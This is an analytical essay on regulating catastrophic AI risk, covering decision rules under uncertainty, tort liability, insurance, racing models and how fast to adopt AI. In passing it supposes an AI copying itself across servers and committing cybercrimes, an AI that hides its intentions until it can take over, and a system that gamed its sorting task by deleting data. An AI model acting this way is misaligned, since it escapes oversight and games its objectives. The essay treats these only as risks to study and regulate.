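Ambiguity aversion is more reasonable than maximin, but somebody has to choose which probabilities count as plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreements about AI, the worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If an ambiguity-averse government treats both estimates as plausible, its decision about permitting AI depends only on the 20% figure. Any organisation that wanted stricter rules could then get them by finding credible experts with higher estimates.

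### Sunstein's principle and its conditions

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein argues that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to see how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. And people may not know the probability at all. The first reason fits easily with expected-loss reasoning, and only the third requires a different decision rule.

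In the 2024 article, Sunstein uses three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls to explain when maximin might be justified: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle, which he illustrates with a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second seems clearly better, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of getting shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which would rule out Pascal's mugger.

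AI meets the third of Rawls's conditions for maximin and, on some views, the first, but the second is much more doubtful. If AI's only benefit were money, people with a γ of 2 might come close to meeting the second condition, since extra wealth soon adds little to their wellbeing. But people who hope that AI will cure their illnesses or double their lifespan care a great deal about the gains. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree, so the case for applying it to AI depends heavily on how much of the medical benefit a restriction would delay.

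Sunstein himself has strong doubts about maximin. He warns of serious problems if removing the worst case would impose high costs, give up large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. The last concern is part of his older objection to strong precautionary principles. *Paralyzing Principle* argues that there are risks on every side, so trying to be cautious about everything would mean "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all".

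In the earlier table, restriction was perfectly safe. Suppose instead that restricting AI could also lead to a catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful country builds it first or because the world lacks a vaccine that AI would have designed. The worst outcome is then −1,000 for both options, so maximin can't choose between them. The same is true if restriction only makes the original catastrophe less likely, which is the most any real law is likely to achieve.

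A government that is averse to ambiguity can still choose between restricting and permitting the AI. If the chance that restriction causes a catastrophe is plausibly as high as 1%, restriction has a value of about −0.1, which is better than the −10.6 from permitting the AI. If that chance is plausibly as high as 4%, the value of restriction falls to −30.4, and the government permits the AI. The paralysis objection is therefore decisive against maximin but much weaker against ambiguity aversion, provided the government is as pessimistic about its own restrictions as it is about AI.

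### Numbers with reasons, or action without numbers

Legal scholars disagree about what regulators should do when nobody can defend a probability estimate. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls such cases a major blind spot in cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies have relied on since 1981, and notes that decision science has no agreed solution. Phillips-Robins would keep the numbers and require written reasons beside them. Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) proposes letting governments regulate first if the danger is serious enough.

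Phillips-Robins, like defenders of forecasting, argues that policymakers can't avoid acting as if they had probabilities, and so thinks deep uncertainty makes no sense as a guide for them. A related argument is that people whose probabilities are inconsistent can lose money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't will spend $1.20 and get back $1.

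Neither argument shows that a government has a single probability in mind. Phillips-Robins is right that every policy is a kind of bet, but people can bet without knowing the odds. A government could restrict the AI in the table whether its best guess was 2% or 20%, or if it had only a range from almost nothing to 3%.

The case against maximin is stronger. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious danger to the millions who take it. If 5 million people took the drug and the danger would harm all of them, the expected number harmed would be 50. A regulator using maximin would still have to reject the drug. Letting regulators ignore dangers below a minimum probability would help, but the minimum should presumably be lower for a virus escaping from a laboratory than for an accident at a nuclear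 plant. Setting it properly requires estimates of both probability and harm, and once regulators have those, they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis.

Phillips-Robins doesn't trust the numbers on their own, however. Calculations involving fat tails and tiny chances of enormous losses can produce strange results, so an agency that relies on them should also explain in ordinary language why its policy is likely to work. Phillips-Robins proposed adding this to Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, partly in the hope that officials who have to explain themselves will think harder, consult more experts and face better questions from Congress and the public.

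Requiring written reasons would expose some bad proposals. Pascal's mugger can always promise more happy days, but he would struggle to explain how he could provide them. An agency that wanted to license large AI models would have to say which dangerous models it expected to catch, how it would recognise them and why developers couldn't avoid the rule. But a detailed explanation can also make an unlikely story more convincing, and officials can usually find reasons for a policy they already want. Written reasons therefore work best as a second test, applied after a policy has passed a numerical one.

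Tokson considers a different case, in which government scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm and most researchers in the field agree, but nobody can calculate the risk precisely. He thinks it would be absurd to do nothing until someone can. Governments already act on rough estimates about pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. Tokson is mainly arguing against Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to restricting people's freedom on such disputed grounds. He says their principle would invalidate a large share of existing law.

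He also denies that estimates of extinction risk are made up. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step from related events and multiply the results. AI already beats humans at chess and many other narrow tasks, which is some evidence about whether it will outperform them generally. Existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. These comparisons make the danger easier to take seriously, but they hardly narrow the probability. The extinction of species under human dominance, for instance, is little help in estimating how likely an AI is to become dominant itself.

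Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. The 2023 survey of AI researchers supports that figure on only one version of its question, but even the lower median of 5% would justify considerable precaution under an expected-value rule. Tokson hardly needs maximin if he trusts these figures, and if he doesn't, he can't use them to establish that the risk is substantial.

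Tokson's version of maximin also differs from the strict rule. He says regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and he describes SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction. Under strict maximin, the bill would be no better than doing nothing, because catastrophe would still be possible and the rule disregards how likely that outcome is. Tokson seems to want something closer to ambiguity aversion, where a lower chance of disaster counts in a measure's favour.

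The two approaches would probably agree on cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents. A moratorium is harder to judge. Phillips-Robins would ask the government to estimate the moratorium's cost and how much it would lower the risk, and to defend both estimates in writing. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocked outweighed the uncertain harms it prevented. To compare them, the government would need at least rough estimates of both, including the chance that the moratorium itself would make things worse.

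## Why might developers take more risk than society would accept?

Even an enormous expected loss gives a government reason to regulate AI only if developers wouldn't take the right precautions on their own. In the accident model, developers would take those precautions if they had to pay for all the harm they caused. But no company can pay for the loss of a civilisation, and competition can lead companies to take risks that none of them would take without rivals.

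### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a system that has a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion. The owners can lose no more than the company itself, so their expected loss is only $5 billion. A $10 billion safety measure that removed the danger would bring society an expected benefit of 50 times its cost, but buying it would leave the owners $5 billion worse off on average.

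The owners would have even less reason to make the accident smaller. Cutting the harm from $50 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $490 billion to society and nothing to them, because the company would go bankrupt either way.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence from studies of pollution that such firms take less care. But a firm that expects to go bankrupt after an accident may spend freely on preventing one, since the money would otherwise go to the victims. This effect matters little when an accident is very unlikely.

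Trout doesn't think the main problem with AI companies is that they are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm they cause. He considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid that much, though several startups probably could not. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He may well be right about a $20 billion accident, but no company could pay for $50 trillion in harm.

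Governments can further weaken the incentive to prevent disasters. If an industry is vital to the economy or to national security, its companies may expect the state to rescue them after a disaster, or at least to pay for the emergency response and the victims' relief. The owners in the example would then bear less than $5 billion.

### Making small accidents pay for large ones

Nobody can sue after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit can deter developers from risking it only through suits over less severe harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked.

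Imagine that an AI system copies itself to other servers and commits a series of cybercrimes before engineers shut it down. The victims' losses might come to $100 million. If the same failure could have led to a catastrophe, then damages of $100 million would greatly understate the risk the developer took. To make the developer face the full expected loss, the punitive damages would have to be

loss from the catastrophe × (chance of catastrophe / chance of a near miss)

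A $50 trillion catastrophe with a 0.01% chance of happening has an expected loss of $5 billion. If a near miss has a 5% chance of happening, the damages for one come to $100 billion, so the developer expects to pay the same $5 billion.

However, a company worth $500 billion can pay the full amount only if near misses are at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, as in the first example, a near miss would have to be certain. The scheme therefore works best when the catastrophe is very unlikely and near misses are fairly common.

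Punitive damages are one part of Weil's larger framework, which Harvard College (2026) summarised when announcing his talk. He would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous, and hold them strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that the law already holds people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers strictly liable.

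Weil concedes that his scheme deters only disasters associated with smaller, more likely accidents, which is the most serious objection to it. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would give courts nothing to punish beforehand.

Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. A developer could, for instance, train a system to avoid the particular crimes that had led to lawsuits. Weil accepts this too in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes making the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. Damages should be high if the cheapest way to prevent the near miss would also have made the catastrophe less likely, and zero if it would have made no difference.

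A court would then have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, the chance of a near miss and the link between them. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100, so two juries could set very different awards for the same accident. A company that can't predict what it will owe may still take more care, but there is no reason to expect it to take the right amount.

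Lawsuits also can't address some of the harm a company causes by competing. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that if a lab's progress leads its rivals to hurry and take less care, making that lab pay for what the rivals do would be neither appropriate nor feasible. He still argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main tool, disagreeing with three scholars who would use it mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. For catastrophes, those scholars seem to have the better case, because Weil's scheme is weakest when a catastrophe comes without warning.

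### When insurers can act as regulators

A company with insurance has less to lose from an accident, so it may take more risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but says the company did not fund the study, asks when insurers can more than make up for this. They can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, ran crash tests long before the federal government did and lobbied for the airbag requirement.

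Premiums also make developers pay now for a distant risk. If an insurer covers $20 billion of harm and thinks there is a 1% chance it will have to pay the full amount, it will charge at least $200 million. A developer that halves the risk saves $100 million immediately, even if its managers never expected an accident.

But $20 billion is only 0.04% of the $50 trillion loss in the first example. Even all $1.1 trillion of surplus capital held by American property and casualty insurers would cover only about 2% of it. Insurers would therefore have to make a catastrophe less likely mainly through their inspections and expertise. Trout thinks they could, because an insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race to build better AI, so it has no reason to let any of them trade safety for speed.

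Insurers have a mixed record as regulators. Trout finds that they do best with a few large customers, large policies and rare but severe accidents. Insurance seems to have reduced the harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but sometimes seems to have increased the harm from frequent, minor pollution. Specialised insurers do better than general ones. Mutuals, which are owned by the companies they insure, do best because their customers keep whatever they save by preventing accidents.

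Insurers do badly at preventing harm when avoiding blame is cheaper. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who helped customers bury damaging information. If the law asks only whether a company followed normal industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping that standard low. Strict liability removes this incentive. Insurers also struggle with harm that appears decades later, as it did with asbestos, and with dangers nobody foresaw, such as the September 11 attacks.

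Without intervention, the insurance market won't cover AI catastrophes. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear and radiological harm, acts of war and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cover far above $500 million would probably be unavailable.

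Trout therefore proposes a law that requires the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not buy it from a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, since such a subsidiary would presumably do little to scrutinize its parent's risks. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't. If the premium were 10% of the maximum payout, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford but a smaller rival might not.

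### What nuclear power shows

The American nuclear industry is the main precedent for this plan. Insurers would not cover the first power plants without government backing, and the plants' operators also insisted on it. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators bought private insurance and the government promised to cover larger losses. Congress later phased out most of that promise. Since 1975, if a major accident at any plant has costs that exceed that plant's private insurance, all operators have had to share them.

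This gave every operator a reason to worry about the others, but Trout says they did not regulate themselves effectively until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The public backlash hurt the whole industry, and operators realised that they were, in a phrase from a history of the period, "hostages of each other". They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The insurer now uses the inspections to set premiums. The institute once forced out two executives of a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

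Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, and it probably is. But Three Mile Island happened even though a specialised private insurer already covered the operators, and nobody knows how many other accidents that insurer prevented. The state backstop did little to reward safety, because the government charged roughly the same fee whatever the risk. The industry's own inspectors relied on a federal regulator that could take away an operator's licence. The precedent is therefore better evidence for combining insurance with regulation than for replacing one with the other. It also took an accident that the industry survived to make the system work.

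### Racing when everybody expects to lose

Even if liability worked perfectly for every accident a court could deal with, competition might still lead developers to take too much risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, which is worth an enormous amount. Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

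If the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies devote a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Each company might prefer a slower and safer race, but a company that slows down alone gives up part of its chance of winning, while everyone shares the benefit of the extra safety.

When enough companies are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though each would expect to lose by achieving it. The reason, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

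Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 100 to a company and that a catastrophe costs every company 1,000, whoever causes it. A company working alone can keep the risk of catastrophe at 8% by being careful. If two companies race, the risk rises to 10%, and each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one company's expected payoffs.

| | Rival stays out | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 12 | −55 |
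| Stay out | 0 | −80 |

Building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies build and expect to lose 55. If both stayed out, neither would lose anything. At a risk of 10%, AGI has an expected value of −10 even for a company that is sure to win, so it isn't worth having.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all, because the same loss appears in every player's calculation and cancels out. That is true only if a company doesn't change the risk by joining. In the example, a second company raises the risk from 8% to 10%, and both companies would stay out if the loss were 3,000 instead of 1,000. Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), fits the example better, because its firms can race forever when the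 risk is low but not when it is high.

However, companies may not believe that they add to the risk. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may expect its entry to make the race safer. If every company thinks so, they will all join, and a larger potential catastrophe will make each more determined to be the one in charge. Trout adds that startup founders tend to be overconfident, and that the developer willing to move fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

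### Do more companies always make the race worse?

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn reached a different answer about the number of companies. Each player in the model chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. All the players end up equally reckless, because a player that is stricter than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

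A given level of restriction can last only if

((N − 1) / N²) × απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ ε

Here N is the number of players, and π is how much the most reckless player values winning, as a share of the loss from a catastrophe. α measures how much a small technical lead improves a player's chance of winning. On the right, ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when a player loosens its restrictions by 1%.

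Suppose that α is 1 and the value of winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Two players will keep loosening their restrictions as long as each 1% loosening reduces the chance of survival by less than about 0.024%. With ten players, the limit falls to about 0.009%, because a slight lead over one rival is worth much more than a slight lead over nine. The danger in this example is therefore greatest with two players. But if even a tiny lead decides who wins, any number of players will drop all their restrictions, however little they value winning.

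In the 2026 model, by contrast, safety uses up resources that could have gone to speed, and adding companies makes the race more dangerous. In both models, competing developers are less careful than a single developer would be. But the models differ on whether going from two companies to five increases or reduces the danger, so a regulator can't assume that breaking up or merging AI companies will improve safety.

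The more companies that could release a dangerous system, the more likely it is that one will, even if they all care only about the public good. If each of ten companies independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the system is safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40%.

### Which policies would slow the race?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances, including binding commitments. If a company can prove that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, its rivals have less reason to hurry, and they can all end up better off. A promise that the company could quietly break would not have this effect.

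Competitive pressure may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the AI race. A rule that slows every company equally hurts each of them much less than slowing down alone. Their requests are therefore some evidence that they feel trapped, although a large company could also want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

In the model, the effect of limiting computing power on safety depends on how many companies are competing. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few enough companies that each would gain by achieving AGI, extra resources also make it safer, because companies spend some of them on safety. Above that number, extra resources make it more dangerous. A tax on AI chips, which Jones suggested to fund safety research, could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one.

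Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the remaining ones enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. The model supports this if safety is the only concern, but even fewer developers would then control a very powerful technology, and a permanent concentration of power is one of the catastrophes that Lashkari listed. A public project that put safety before speed could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to be more careful. If it gave in to the pressure to hurry, though, it would become another competitor.

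### What already restrains developers

AI developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the factory's smoke. According to Polborn, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, said he would stop if the chance of destroying all life on Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", but Compton took the danger seriously without a regulator making him do so.

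Fear of death restrains developers less than one might expect. An employee who values avoiding a 1% chance of death at $100,000, Jones's figure, might reasonably accept that risk for shares worth several million dollars. Even a founder who valued their life at $1 billion would accept it for a gain of more than $10 million. Their neighbours face the same risk but don't get the shares. If a rival would build the system anyway, staying out may do little to protect anyone.

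Customers also restrain developers. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for making AI do what people want. Trout largely agrees about everyday failures. Businesses won't trust an unreliable system with important work, so a developer that stops its models from making things up will win customers.

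Customers reward only the safety they can see. A company that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% doesn't make its product work any better day to day, and most of the people it protects aren't its customers. Rivals can also copy much of its safety research without paying for it. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers said the field should give safety research a higher priority. When the question mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more research, but fewer wanted much more. This is modest evidence that the rare, severe risks are the neglected ones.

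Concern for its reputation also gives a company only limited reason to be careful. A serious AI accident could hurt the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt the nuclear industry's, so a careless company would bear only part of the damage.

A government would not necessarily do better. Officials may be too cautious, because they are likely to be blamed for an accident they allowed but much less likely to be blamed for a cure that arrived five years late. They can also be too lenient, through the political delay that Sunstein warned about. When governments have sold insurance, as with American flood cover, they have struggled to charge prices that match the risk.

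National governments can also take more risk than the world would accept, for reasons similar to the companies'. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counts only American lives will ignore about 96% of the deaths in an extinction. Governments also race each other. Polborn's original example was the wartime competition between the United States and Germany to build the atomic bomb. A government that believes a hostile country will build AGI first may relax the rules meant to slow its own companies.

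## Does uncertainty favour waiting or going ahead?

A rule that slows every developer at once gives people more time. The value of that time depends on what they would learn and whether they could still act on it.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a society could use a new kind of AI for two periods. There is a 90% chance that the AI is safe, in which case it adds 20 units of wellbeing in each period of use. Otherwise it is dangerous and costs 100 units per period. Once the society starts using it, it can't stop. The expected value of going ahead now is

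0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16

A planner choosing between now and never would go ahead. But suppose researchers will find out by the end of the first period whether the AI is dangerous. A society that waits can then use it only if it is safe, which is worth

0.9 × 20 = 18

Waiting is better, even though going ahead has a positive expected value and the planner isn't risk-averse. By waiting, society gives up an expected gain of 8 in the first period, including any lives that better medicine would have saved. In return, it avoids an expected loss of 10 in the second period from being stuck with a dangerous AI. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

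| | Go ahead now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Society can't stop, and researchers find the answer | 16 | 18 |
| Society can stop, and researchers find the answer | 26 | 18 |
| Society can't stop, and nobody learns anything | 16 | 8 |

If the society could stop using a dangerous AI, it should go ahead, because a mistake would harm it for only one period. It should also go ahead if it would learn nothing by waiting, since it would face the same gamble later with less time left to enjoy the gains. In this example, waiting makes sense only if the harm is irreversible and the society would learn something useful in the meantime.

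Extinction is irreversible, but people can't learn about the danger from the extinction itself, so the case for waiting depends on their finding other evidence in time. This reason to wait differs from the one in Bostrom's model, where research makes the AI safer. Here, people only learn how dangerous the AI already is.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector would like to switch back, but some can't. For example, schools might be unable to stop students using chatbots even after discovering that chatbots harm learning.

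In their model, people learn simply because time passes. If a disaster is coming, it has a fixed chance of arriving each year, so every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

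A sector should switch once

extra output now > chance of a disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × discounted loss from being stuck

The least harmful sectors should switch first, and the rest should follow as the evidence improves. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology can be worth adopting later, because they assume that the harm grows along with the technology's power and that a stuck sector stays stuck forever. They discount the future at 4% a year, so harm that grows at 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its first year's amount, while harm that grows at 3.8% adds up to 500 times. With faster growth, a short delay also loses a smaller share of the technology's total value, because more of that value lies in the distant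 future.

The result depends heavily on sectors being stuck with the technology forever. If they could escape after 20 years, the most dangerous sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 15 years and the slower one after about 25, so faster growth would again favour faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefits. Their model can't handle growth above the 4% discount rate, because the future would then have infinite value, and this excludes the 10% growth that Jones considered. I think the case for adopting a possibly harmful technology gradually is much stronger than the case for adopting it more slowly when it grows faster.

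Private companies would adopt the technology too fast in this model because they ignore part of the harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also shows why one tax on all AI use may not fix this. Disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so the sector that should adopt it last could be among the first. A uniform tax slows adoption without changing the order. The government could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, and let the others choose freely.

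### When people learn only by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people would learn just as much if nobody used the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and considers the opposite case, in which people discover harms only through use. In that case, if a third of the economy uses a harmful AI in the first period, there is a one in three chance that somebody notices the harm by the end of the period.

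In the two-period example, the society would then learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth only 8. The best choice is to use the AI in 90% of the economy at first, which is worth 16.1, slightly more than using it everywhere. Keeping the AI out of the remaining 10% limits the damage if someone finds a problem, but it also makes finding one less likely.

Learning through use can even justify trying an AI when each period of use has a negative expected value. If the chance of danger is 17% instead of 10%, that value is slightly negative, and a society that couldn't learn would never start. A society that learns in the way Gans describes should try the AI in about half the economy, even though it can't undo the adoption. If it could stop at any time, it should try the AI everywhere as long as the chance of danger was below about 29%.

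The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best amount of use in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would go ahead on today's evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | Use can be undone | Use can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | More use | Less for optimists, more for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

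Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can reveal many of a drug's dangers before it goes on sale. They are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes behaviour once millions use it. Gans is mostly concerned with harms like misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks. In his model, society always survives the first period and can respond to what it has learned. People would have to learn about the risk of extinction from smaller failures, which might not occur.

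In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Their value depends on how much a small trial reveals. In the original example, with a 10% chance of danger, a trial in a tenth of the economy would be worth 17.8 if it were certain to expose a dangerous AI, nearly as much as waiting for researchers to find the answer. If the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, as Gans's model implies, it would be worth 9.7, and the society would do better to go ahead almost everywhere.

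Governments can also make AI easier to give up. Gans suggests funding several different designs, so that there is an alternative if the leading one turns out to be harmful. He notes that the nuclear industry settled on its reactor designs for military reasons, although other designs might have been safer and more efficient. In the two-period example, being able to switch back raises the value of going ahead from 16 to 26.

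### A limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that may be good or bad, which people can learn about both by using it and by waiting. A company decides how far to scale it up and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less than society about the harm or more about the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants.

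They look for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the company might know or want. The answer is a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology by each date. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information. It then lets the company go no faster than that, and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives.

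In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and society does as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself. If the company knows more, the outcome can only improve. A company that is less cautious than society but still goes slower than the limit must have a good reason, so society gains from the delay too. A tax would be less reliable, because a tax that stops a company expecting modest profits may not stop a company expecting enormous profits.

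Another advantage of the cap is that the regulator will still want to enforce it later, which is useful for a government whose promises companies might doubt. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no other rule has both this property and the same worst-case guarantee, although we can't infer from a model that real officials would resist political pressure.

The guarantee means only that no other rule does better in the worst case, given the regulator's own estimates of the danger and the benefits. A catastrophe is still possible. If the regulator thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% when 5% would be more reasonable, it will set the limit far too high. The model also has only one company, so it doesn't cover a foreign rival that ignores the limit.

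### Risk from each year and risk from each step

Waiting can be dangerous if the world is already at risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which builds up while humanity stays at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to the next level. For example, the yearly chance that existing nuclear weapons are used is a state risk, while the danger from an untried experiment is a transition risk.

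State risk depends on how long each stage lasts:

cumulative hazard = the sum, over all stages, of (hazard rate × time spent in that stage)

If the total is H, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose today's technology carries a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe for 20 more years, and more advanced technology then carries a 1% yearly risk for 30 years, after which humanity is safe. The total chance of a catastrophe is about 29%. If progress is twice as fast, each period lasts half as long and the total chance falls to about 16%. The more dangerous period then starts 10 years early, so people alive between years 10 and 20 face five times the yearly risk they would have faced otherwise, but that period also ends 25 years early.

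A society that stopped at today's level would face a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year indefinitely and would almost certainly suffer one eventually, but its risk over the next 50 years would be under 10%. Somebody who cares mainly about people now alive might therefore choose to stop, while somebody more concerned with humanity's long-term survival would want to get through the dangerous period quickly.

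Speed makes no difference to transition risk if each step is equally dangerous whenever it happens. Ten experiments, each with a 2% chance of disaster, carry a total risk of about 18%, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Only skipping some of them would reduce it. But hurrying may make each step more dangerous. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which says that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk doubles, even though the danger lasts half as long.

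Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the danger to pass. Since the value people place on staying alive rises with income, a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. Yearly risk can therefore rise at first and then fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. This offers some support for the "time of perils" that Thorstad doubted, but only if governments act on people's growing willingness to pay.

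They point out that the argument for speed works only if the world is already on course to become safer and every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while the dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Making AI more powerful without making it correspondingly safer is much closer to that example than to equal acceleration.

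In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting all technological progress forever, but a much weaker one against temporarily pausing one technology, because work on vaccines, computer security and AI safety could continue during the pause.

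### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines state and transition risk in a model of one AI lab. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) The lab divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger AI and researching safety. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second.

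The monthly hazard rate is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the risk from having the current model in use, k is the risk from each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to S halves the risk. Safety knowledge lasts, so research done early also protects against later and more dangerous models.

Gan asks whether a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first is to cap the monthly hazard at about 5% in total, or 1.6% for each of three leading companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake the lab.

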